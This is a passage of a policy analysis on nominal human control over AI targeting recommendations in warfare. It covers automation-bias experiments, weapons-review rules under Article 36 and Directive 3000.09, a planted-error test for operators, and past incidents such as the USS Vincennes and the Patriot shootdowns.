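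Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate knowledge therefore seems to have made people more likely to follow the advice than minimal knowledge did. But the figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure the influence of the advice, not the errors it caused. The task was also hard enough to give people good reason to take advice, since on average they identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

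In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 participants from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. The cadets were no better at using good advice. In both groups, participants refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, although some of them may have been confident in their first answer.

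Another of their results bears on certification. Before any statistical adjustment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The rate for civilians was almost the same in both cases. The cadets' behaviour is reasonable if the testing was good, but it also suggests that a certificate can make a well-prepared operator more likely to defer, including when the certified system is wrong.

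Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by framing the task as drone warfare and reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

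| Experiment | Participants | Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | Accuracy before the robot's opinion | Accuracy after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 135 | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Online | 423 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

When participants gave way to the robot, they had enough time to decide but no longer had the information they needed. They could look at the unmarked image for as long as they wanted, but this could not bring the information back. They had also committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, whereas the van operator saw the system's recommendation first and may never have formed an independent view.

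The participants' deference was less foolish than it looks from the figures, because they did not know that the opinions were random and received no feedback on their accuracy. Those in the online experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. An operator is in much the same position when superiors describe a system as certified and highly accurate.

Some evidence points the other way. *Robots in the moral loop*, a November 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that participants often doubted the robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following its advice blindly. People may resist a machine's advice on whether killing is right more readily than its identification of an object. Such doubt would not have helped the family in the van, because the operator never reached the moral question.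 People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Among the aviators whom Ranes and colleagues tested, self-reported trust did not predict how much they used the automation.

None of these experiments can establish how often trained operators approve wrong targets in a war. The participants faced no danger, and nobody would investigate their mistakes. The cadets typically took 12 minutes, whereas a real operator may have months to get used to a reliable system. In the identification tasks, the advice was wrong far more often than one time in twenty, and participants did not have to weigh civilian harm against a military advantage. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model military procedure. Real operators may take more care because the deaths are real, or less because they are exhausted and the system has been right all week. The experiments do show that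 people give up correct answers under the influence of a machine, at rates that vary widely with the person and the task.

### What training and design can change

The West Point result is the best evidence here that preparation helps, but it does not prove that training caused the cadets' advantage. The cadets volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited completed the test. They knew more about AI than the civilians and were better at recognising aircraft, identifying 77 per cent correctly during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more common. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences. It is unknown whether the advantage lasts through months of approving strikes.

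Experience with AI may help people use advice more selectively. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study, among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using an AI adviser was about 50 per cent for those with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

Training has limits if the equipment encourages users to defer to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. CSET recommends that users meet qualification standards for understanding a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that favours designs that prompt users to question an output and verify it independently. Explaining the output is a less certain remedy, because simplistic or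 mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment, participants answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Forming a view first probably protects people from overtrust only if they have good evidence for that view.

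Kahn is fairly hopeful about armies, because they can test systems thoroughly, train their users and dictate procedures to a degree that few civilian organisations can. But the remedies take time and people. Spending two minutes on each recommendation in the van case would take 240 minutes, enough to occupy two operators for the whole shift without a pause. A commander who adopted the system to save staff and time would have to give up part of that saving.

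### Why approval logs reveal so little

The van case shows why an army cannot conclude that human control is nominal just because its records show operators approving nearly everything. Such operators may still be checking the recommendations. The table gives the average result of one shift for five imaginary operators, each of whom receives 114 correct recommendations and six wrong ones.

| Operator | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations refused | Approval rate |
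|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 20% of the errors | 4.8 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches 90% of the errors | 0.6 | 0 | 95.5% |
| Catches every error | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 5.7 | 5.7 | 95% |

The operator who catches 20 per cent of the errors approves eight times as many wrong strikes as the one who catches 90 per cent, yet their approval rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points. Over a single shift that is about four extra refusals, which a supervisor could easily attribute to chance or to poor data that day. Over many shifts the gap would become statistically clear, but the supervisor still could not tell from approval rates how well an operator catches errors, because the perfect operator and the one who refuses at random have identical rates, although the second lets almost every error through.

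An operator's approval rate is therefore weak evidence of whether their control is real or a façade. To judge that, an army would need to know which recommendations were wrong, but the log records only what the operator did with them. Review times would help a little by exposing an operator who approved targets in two seconds, but one who took a full minute may have been looking at an uninformative picture.

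### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer distinguish a person's role, the duties for which others hold that person accountable, from causal responsibility, which is how much the person actually influences the outcome. An army can make an operator fully accountable for an attack while giving the operator hardly any influence over its outcome.

Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A certain event has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. If an outcome has several possible values, each with probability p, its entropy is

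H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let X be the operator's decision to attack or not, and let Y be the system's classification of the object as a target or a non-target. For a weapon that carries out whatever the operator decides, the measure is

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the operator's decision before anyone knows the system's classification, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is 0 if the classification predicts the operator's decision exactly and 1 if it doesn't help predict the decision at all.

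In an invented example, a system classifies 100 objects, 20 of which are real targets. It labels 24 objects as targets, 16 correctly and eight wrongly, and misses the other four real targets. A careful operator with a separate source of information spots six of the eight errors and attacks the remaining 18 labelled objects. The operator also attacks two of the four targets that the system missed.

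This operator attacks 20 of the 100 objects, which gives H(X) = 0.722 bits. The operator attacks 75 per cent of the 24 labelled targets, for an entropy of 0.811, and 2.6 per cent of the other 76 objects, for an entropy of 0.176. Weighting these entropies by group size gives H(X|Y) = 0.24 × 0.811 + 0.76 × 0.176 = 0.328. The score is 0.328 / 0.722, or about 0.45.

| Operator | Real targets attacked (of 20) | Non-targets attacked (of 80) | Responsibility score |
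|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the system every time | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Checks against a separate source | 18 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Tosses a coin for each object | 10 | 40 | 1 |

The example has to include objects that the system classified as non-targets, because the van log contains only recommendations to attack. Y therefore never varies, and knowing it cannot reduce the uncertainty about X. An operator who refused even one recommendation would score 1, and the formula would give zero divided by zero for an operator who approved all 120.

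Douer and Meyer calculated scores for a simulated weapon and a perfectly rational operator. The score depended mainly on how well each could distinguish targets from other objects. When the machine's ability was more than twice the operator's, the score fell below 20 per cent, and at three times it was close to zero. The score rose again if the operator valued the outcomes very differently from the system's designers, for example by treating a civilian death as much worse than they did. The score was the same whether the operator had to approve an attack or merely failed to stop it, but this result leaves out time pressure, under which a default is likely to matter most.

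The model also assumes that the operator knows exactly how reliable the machine is and that the statistical pattern of targets and errors stays the same over time. The second assumption would no longer hold if an enemy started moving troops in civilian vans.

A more basic limit of the formula is that it measures independence from the machine, not good judgment. The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score while attacking 40 objects that are not targets. An excellent operator who examines every object and always reaches the same correct answer as an excellent machine scores 0, the same as someone who approves without looking. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate an arrangement, but it cannot by itself prove that control is nominal. Distinguishing the diligent operator from the idle one requires cases in which the machine is wrong and someone knows it. An army can create such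 cases in a test far more easily than it can find them in a war.

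## What weapons reviews and tests measure, and what they miss

Before an army certifies a weapon as under human control, its lawyers judge whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, and its engineers test whether it performs as expected. Both can work carefully and still not measure how often an operator catches a wrong recommendation.

### The legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. The review covers a type of weapon and its expected use, but the duty to verify a target applies anew to each attack.

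A weapon fails review if a treaty bans it, as with blinding lasers, or if nobody could direct it at a military target. Most weapons pass because they have some lawful use. The van system would probably pass too, since an army can lawfully use software that finds military vehicles and is right 95 per cent of the time. But the lawyers can also attach conditions to their approval. They could approve the system for tanks in open country but not for vans in towns, or require operators to spend two minutes on each recommendation. To choose such conditions sensibly, they need evidence of how operators behave, which an accuracy figure for the software does not provide.

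Each state conducts its own reviews, as the treaty sets no procedure and no international body checks the results. Lawyers in the defence ministry or armed forces usually lead the work, with advice from engineers, doctors and officers. The duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined. Article 36 places no duty on companies, and a state that buys a weapon abroad must still determine for itself whether its use would be lawful, although it may use the seller's test data. It is less clear whether the duty covers decision-support software. Such software destroys nothing by itself, but it may count as a means or method of warfare because it shapes how an army attacks.

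*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a legal review whenever the armed forces intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The reviewing lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

Outsiders rarely see the results of weapons reviews. Article 36 does not require states to publish them, and publishing a full review could reveal a weapon's abilities and weaknesses to an enemy. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on Directive 3000.09's review process for any particular weapon. The public may therefore learn that a weapon passed but not what the reviewers asked or what evidence they had.

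### Directive 3000.09, step by step

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the directive must undergo software checks and realistic testing, however the armed forces buy them. Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from three senior officials. The first comes before formal development, which begins roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, when the armed forces make the weapon available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both rounds.

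| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third approver | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the capabilities they need to exercise it | Developers have demonstrated that the equipment, procedures and training allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area; otherwise it stops or asks the operator | Operators can activate and deactivate functions by clear procedures |
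| Risk to others | The design and plan for use account for risks to non-targets | A monitoring regime can identify risky changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

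Four groups of weapons escape this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the armed forces intend them to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets, as the Phalanx does with missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
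- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Officials must document the reason for an exemption before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive a required senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of such waivers.

The van system would probably fall within the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons if the US Army owned it. The directive's definition covers software that identifies potential targets, draws an operator's attention to them and ranks those the operator has selected, provided the operator retains control over the decision to select each target. Nominal control would arguably fail that condition. But a programme that has classified its product as semi-autonomous does not have to submit it to the three officials who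 would ask for a demonstration of human judgment. An approval button can therefore help a system avoid the most senior review of whether the operator's approval reflects human judgment.

Despite this exemption, the system must still undergo legal review and testing, and the armed forces must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgment. But if the Army regarded the recommendation software as a separate product rather than part of a weapon system, the directive would not apply to that software.

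The directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objthat commanders or operators did not intend to target. The van operator intended to strike the van, mistakenly believing it was military. A tester who took the definition literally could record the strike as intended because a person approved it. A better reading would count it as unintended, since nobody meant to attack a civilian family, and the Department of Defense lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of failure. Testers need to choose a reading before they count unintended engagements. Otherwise, they could record the machine's errors as the operator's intended targets whenever the operator approved the strike.

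### Whether the directive has changed since June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defence to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the stated purpose was to keep pace with rapidly evolving capabilities.

As of early December, the January 2023 directive was the latest publicly known version. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update. Later coverage of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare describes new memoranda and a proposed command, but not a new directive.

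The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without releasing the new text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it publicly, and that the change became known only when Bloomberg reviewed the document. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

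Revising the directive could make the review stricter or weaker. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would make it harder to leave recommendation software outside the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared a weaker review, and in a letter of 12 June asked the defence secretary what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the existing directive showed serious attention to policy but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

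### How nominal control can pass

A weapon under only nominal human control can pass an honest review if reviewers concentrate on the weapon's features, tests are easier than actual use, the operator's mistakes don't show up in average results, and the arrangement for human control changes after approval.

An approval step, a stop function and a clear status display are easy to inspect. A reviewer can confirm that the weapon does not fire until the operator presses a button, and can time how quickly the stop command works. These checks are necessary, because an operator who cannot refuse has no control. But the van system would pass all of them on the day it killed the family, because the checks show only what an operator could do.

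Operators also tend to work in better conditions in tests than in war. They have usually trained recently, know that someone is watching and have a limited number of targets to consider. The experiments on automation bias suggest that heavy workloads and long experience with a reliable aid can both make people more inclined to follow it. In a two-hour trial with 12 vehicles, an operator would have ten minutes for each one, compared with 20 seconds in the van case. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic conditions but sets no minimum workload, shift length or number of wrong recommendations.

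Average accuracy hides the errors that matter most here. Suppose testers score the operator and the software together, and the operator never refuses a correct recommendation. With the van system, an operator who approves everything scores 95 per cent, and one who catches 90 per cent of the errors scores 99.5 per cent. If the pass mark is 95 per cent, both pass, although the first operator added nothing to the software's accuracy.

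Small tests make this worse. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a test with 40 recommendations contains two wrong ones on average, and there is a 13 per cent chance that it contains none. If it contains two, an operator who misses half of all errors has a one-in-four chance of catching both. That operator could then get a perfect score on the test but approve three wrong strikes in an average shift.

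Finally, software, data and working practices change after approval. The directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially", but it gives no numerical threshold. Suppose an update makes the van system more sensitive, and it produces 240 recommendations per shift instead of 120. If staffing does not change, the operator has half as much time for each decision. An engineer might still reasonably regard the update as minor, because the error rate and the types of target stay the same.

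The argument proves that nominal human control can pass a review, but not that it has passed any particular one. Secrecy makes it hard to estimate how often this happens, and some test teams may already measure operators' mistakes without telling the public.

### How far the existing rules answer the argument

Defenders of the American system can reply that its rules already address all of this. Before a weapon is fielded, its developers must show that the whole arrangement, including training and procedures, allows human judgment, so giving the operator a button should not be enough. The Pentagon's operational test office oversees standards for realistic testing and checks whether the weapons it supervises have met them. The armed forces must test later changes and monitor whether new conditions call for more tests. A separate Pentagon instruction covers human factors in purchasing. A competent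 tester applying these rules would ask about operators' workload and fatigue.

The directive is strong evidence against any claim that American reviewers look only at hardware, and it gives officials all the authority they need to demand better evidence about operators. But it does not require anyone to measure what share of wrong recommendations operators catch, or to set a minimum share below which the weapon fails. Whether a programme measures this share depends on the people running it.

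Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found a similar weakness in the rules for buying military software. They invented a programme much like the van system, in which software combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person who makes the final decision. They traced it through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

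Guidance on testing AI received the highest rating. Guidance on the other four subjects (data, cybersecurity and traceability, later maintenance, and human oversight) received "partial". On oversight, Lugo and Davis found plenty of general principles, but no fixed mechanism in the pathway's core instruction for verifying, before a programme moves from planning into development, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. The instruction does not require an oversight plan or a dedicated review, so whether a programme has them may depend on whether its team knows the supplementary guidance.

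Ordinary software checks are generally enough for flight-planning software because a planner can compare a proposed route with known figures for fuel, weight and weather. The operator of a targeting system, however, must judge a probabilistic recommendation and notice when the software is operating in conditions it handles badly.

Lugo and Davis also support the concern about later changes. They found no clear points at which declining performance or retraining must trigger a new authorisation, and they warn that teams may treat major model changes as ordinary updates. They also found no clear requirement to link each release to the exact data, model and settings behind it. Investigators of a wrongful strike might therefore be unable to establish which version had recommended the target or why it differed from the version that officials approved.

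These findings are limited because one analyst made all the ratings, the programme was imaginary, and the study examined written guidance for the planning stage rather than the conduct of real teams. The study's list of governing documents also omits Directive 3000.09, which would add requirements for a targeting system that counts as part of a weapon. The study therefore shows a gap in the core rules for buying software, but it does not show that the United States has no rule on human oversight.

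Newer rules address part of the problem of changing software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires humans to review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Human review might catch a dangerous line of code, but the rules do not require reviewers to check whether operators can keep up with the new version.

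### The Senate bill and the test office

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill for 2027, which would write much of the directive's review process into law and explain in more detail what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give the people in control adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection.

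Most of these criteria concern features, so the van system could satisfy many of them with its existing button and screen. It might fail the criterion of "adequate" monitoring data if officials interpreted it strictly, because one image is not enough to judge who is using a van. The records would be more useful than an ordinary approval log because they would include the data behind each recommendation. Investigators could use that data to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong and compare them with what the operator approved.

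The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a system recommended striking a school bus and an alert operator refused, the incident could be used in training and testing. The repository would still miss errors nobody discovered. For example, a wrongful strike on a van could remain in the records as a successful attack on a military vehicle unless someone investigated the deaths.

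The bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request for the same year. Long trials with tired operators and many targets need staff, simulators and time. A smaller office would probably have to examine fewer weapons or rely more on tests by the services that want to field them.

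Another provision would establish a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would know how its troops use the weapons, which could make its tests more realistic. The command would also have a stake in the results, so an independent office would become more important.

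The bill was not yet law in early December. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint House and Senate version, and that defence spending was the main point of contention. If the two chambers do not finish before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses. Even then, its approach to autonomous weapons might survive, because the committee's text largely follows a proposal by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Reed is in line to chair the committee in January.

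### Legal reviews in ten days

While the Senate was considering more detailed requirements, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. It calls for legal reviews to be completed generally within 10 days of reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant interim approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk.

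The short deadline is easier to defend for these counter-drone weapons than for a system that selects vans as targets. Drones carry no passengers, and bases under attack may suffer casualties while they wait for approval. The main legal concerns are harm from falling debris, stray shots or jamming, and mistakes about which aircraft are hostile. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that, under the memorandum's principles, delivering equipment counts as a success only if operators have the training and authority to use it lawfully and safely.

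However, the memorandum makes refusing a request more work than approving it. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force responsible for counter-drone work. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a version dated 5 November also tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". These rules give reviewers an incentive to approve, just as operators would have if they had to give written reasons only for refusals. Refusals need reasons, but a fairer procedure would also require approvers to record what they did not test.

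The November version also rerouted completed legal reviews, which now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and deleted a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. Nobody has explained the deletion publicly. It may reflect only an administrative reorganisation, and it does not show that the Pentagon abolished fielding reviews.

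### A test that would detect nominal control

An army could test whether human control is only nominal by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into a realistic stream and counting how many of them the operators reject. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The military test would have to run in a simulator or an exercise where approving a recommendation doesn't fire a weapon.

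Suppose the army wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator catches at least 90 per cent of errors. If the operator's true catch rate is c, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching n errors in a row is cⁿ. An operator below the required standard would therefore achieve a perfect run with a probability of less than 0.9ⁿ. The test must be long enough to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

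0.9²⁸ = 0.052, but 0.9²⁹ = 0.047

The operator therefore has to catch 29 errors without a miss. Showing 29 wrong recommendations in a row would be quick but unrealistic, because the operator would soon expect every recommendation to be wrong. At the natural error rate of 5 per cent, the test needs 29 / 0.05 = 580 recommendations, which is almost five shifts in the van case.

| Catch rate the army wants to show | Catches needed without a miss | Recommendations at a 5% error rate | Recommendations at a 1% error rate |
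|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 280 | 1,400 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 580 | 2,900 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 |

A more accurate system needs a longer test because its operators see fewer errors. But the army can find the worst cases of nominal control with a test that fits into a single shift. An operator who catches only 20 per cent of errors has less than one chance in 3,000 of catching five in a row.

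If operators must catch all 29 wrong recommendations to pass, even a good operator who catches 95 per cent of errors would fail more than three-quarters of the time. The army could allow one miss with the same level of confidence if it used 46 wrong recommendations, or two misses if it used 61. If 5 per cent of all recommendations are wrong, those tests would need 920 and 1,220 recommendations in total. The same operator would pass the longest test about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the shortest.

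The testers must also count how many correct recommendations the operator refuses. Otherwise, an operator who refused everything would pass. In the basic test, 551 of the 580 recommendations are correct, which is enough for a good estimate of how often the operator refuses unnecessarily.

The value of the result depends on the planted errors. A tractor labelled as a tank is easier to catch than a family van labelled as a military vehicle, so testers should draw on real mistakes and near misses. They should report difficult types of error separately, since an operator might catch every tractor but miss every van. They should also give operators their usual workload and spread the errors across the shift, including its last half-hour. If ten operators share the 29 errors, the result describes the group, and one operator who approves everything could go unnoticed.

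One failed test is not enough to tell whether the operator or the arrangement is at fault. To find out, the army can repeat the test with new errors of similar difficulty, but give operators two minutes per recommendation and live video. If the same operators now catch 90 per cent of the errors instead of 20, they were capable of judging the targets and the original arrangement prevented them from doing so. If several careful operators still miss most of the errors, they probably need other information, or the army should not use the system for such targets.

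Even this test covers only part of meaningful control. A simulator cannot fully reproduce the fear of leaving soldiers unprotected, and an operator who catches a misidentified van may still be unable to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. Testers can at least include a simulated commander who demands faster approvals and see whether operators still refuse to approve wrong targets.

The basic test takes 9 hours and 40 minutes at one recommendation per minute. Preparing realistic errors would take much longer, but an army could do that before it asked for approval. The lawyers could then see how often operators caught the errors, even if they had only ten days for their review.

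## Four incidents: who decided and who answered for it

Testers in a simulator know which recommendations are wrong, but investigators of a real killing have to reconstruct what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide. Four incidents recur in arguments about human control: the USS Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Israel's reported use of the Lavender system in Gaza, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. None of them involved a fully autonomous weapon attacking people without anyone's approval. Official investigators published findings on the first two, but the account of Lavender comes from unnamed officers, and the Pentagon has not released its report on Minab.

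### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis could engage targets automatically if a crew set it to, but that morning it only tracked the aircraft and displayed the data. The crew had to identify the aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

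Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the formal military investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian identification code. But Rogers's crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One operator had reported a military code, probably because the equipment was still set to listen to Bandar Abbas airfield and picked up another aircraft there. The crew also checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight.

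Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Fogarty thought that stress and fixation on an expected attack might have led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. The displays made this easier because they showed altitude in small figures, and a crew member had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

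The commander of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. This suggests a careful officer had a fair chance of avoiding the mistake, though the Sides was not in a gun battle.

Nobody was punished. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a recommendation to censure the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and Rogers later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, settled a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The settlement included $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed. American courts dismissed the families' lawsuit against the United States and the makers of Aegis.

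The computer had the right altitude, but the crew misread or misreported it, which contradicts the common account that they trusted the computer blindly. The incident is good evidence that someone with real authority, several minutes to decide and correct data on board can still make a terrible decision. But the false identification came from the crew, so we can't infer much from it about operators who accept a machine's choice of target.

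### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

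In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry's 2004 findings, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

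The board listed several causes: the breadth of the software's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules for opening fire, the crew's training, the failed identification equipment and how commanders had routed aircraft. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats, with little on false alarms.

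The soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but almost no way to tell whether the label on the screen was wrong. Refusing to fire would have meant risking their lives on the chance that it was. Although they made the decision to launch, their control was close to nominal.

The shootdown of the F/A-18 comes closer to a machine acting alone. The Patriot had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original Directive 3000.09, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). By his account, a battalion officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to readiness, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready. The soldiers had chosen the mode and prepared the launchers, but on this account nobody had ordered that shot. The Patriot was still a supervised weapon firing at what it had classified as a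 missile, so the case differs from that of a machine sent to find and attack people.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report whose summary appeared in 2005. It criticised poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between units, and a largely automatic operating procedure, with operators trained to trust the software. That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

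Those numbers would have made even a very accurate classifier dangerous. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong. That error rate is hypothetical, but the board made the same general point, that even very rare failures could kill people when so many friendly aircraft were in view of so many batteries.

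The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. No court martial over either shootdown, or payment by Raytheon, the manufacturer, is publicly known. Of the four incidents, the Patriot cases are the best documented examples of soldiers following a machine's wrong classification. They offer little evidence about protecting civilians, because the soldiers believed they were shooting at missiles and the dead were allied airmen.

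### Lavender in Gaza

The Lavender case concerns the deliberate selection of people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a system that analysed surveillance data on Gaza's population and rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

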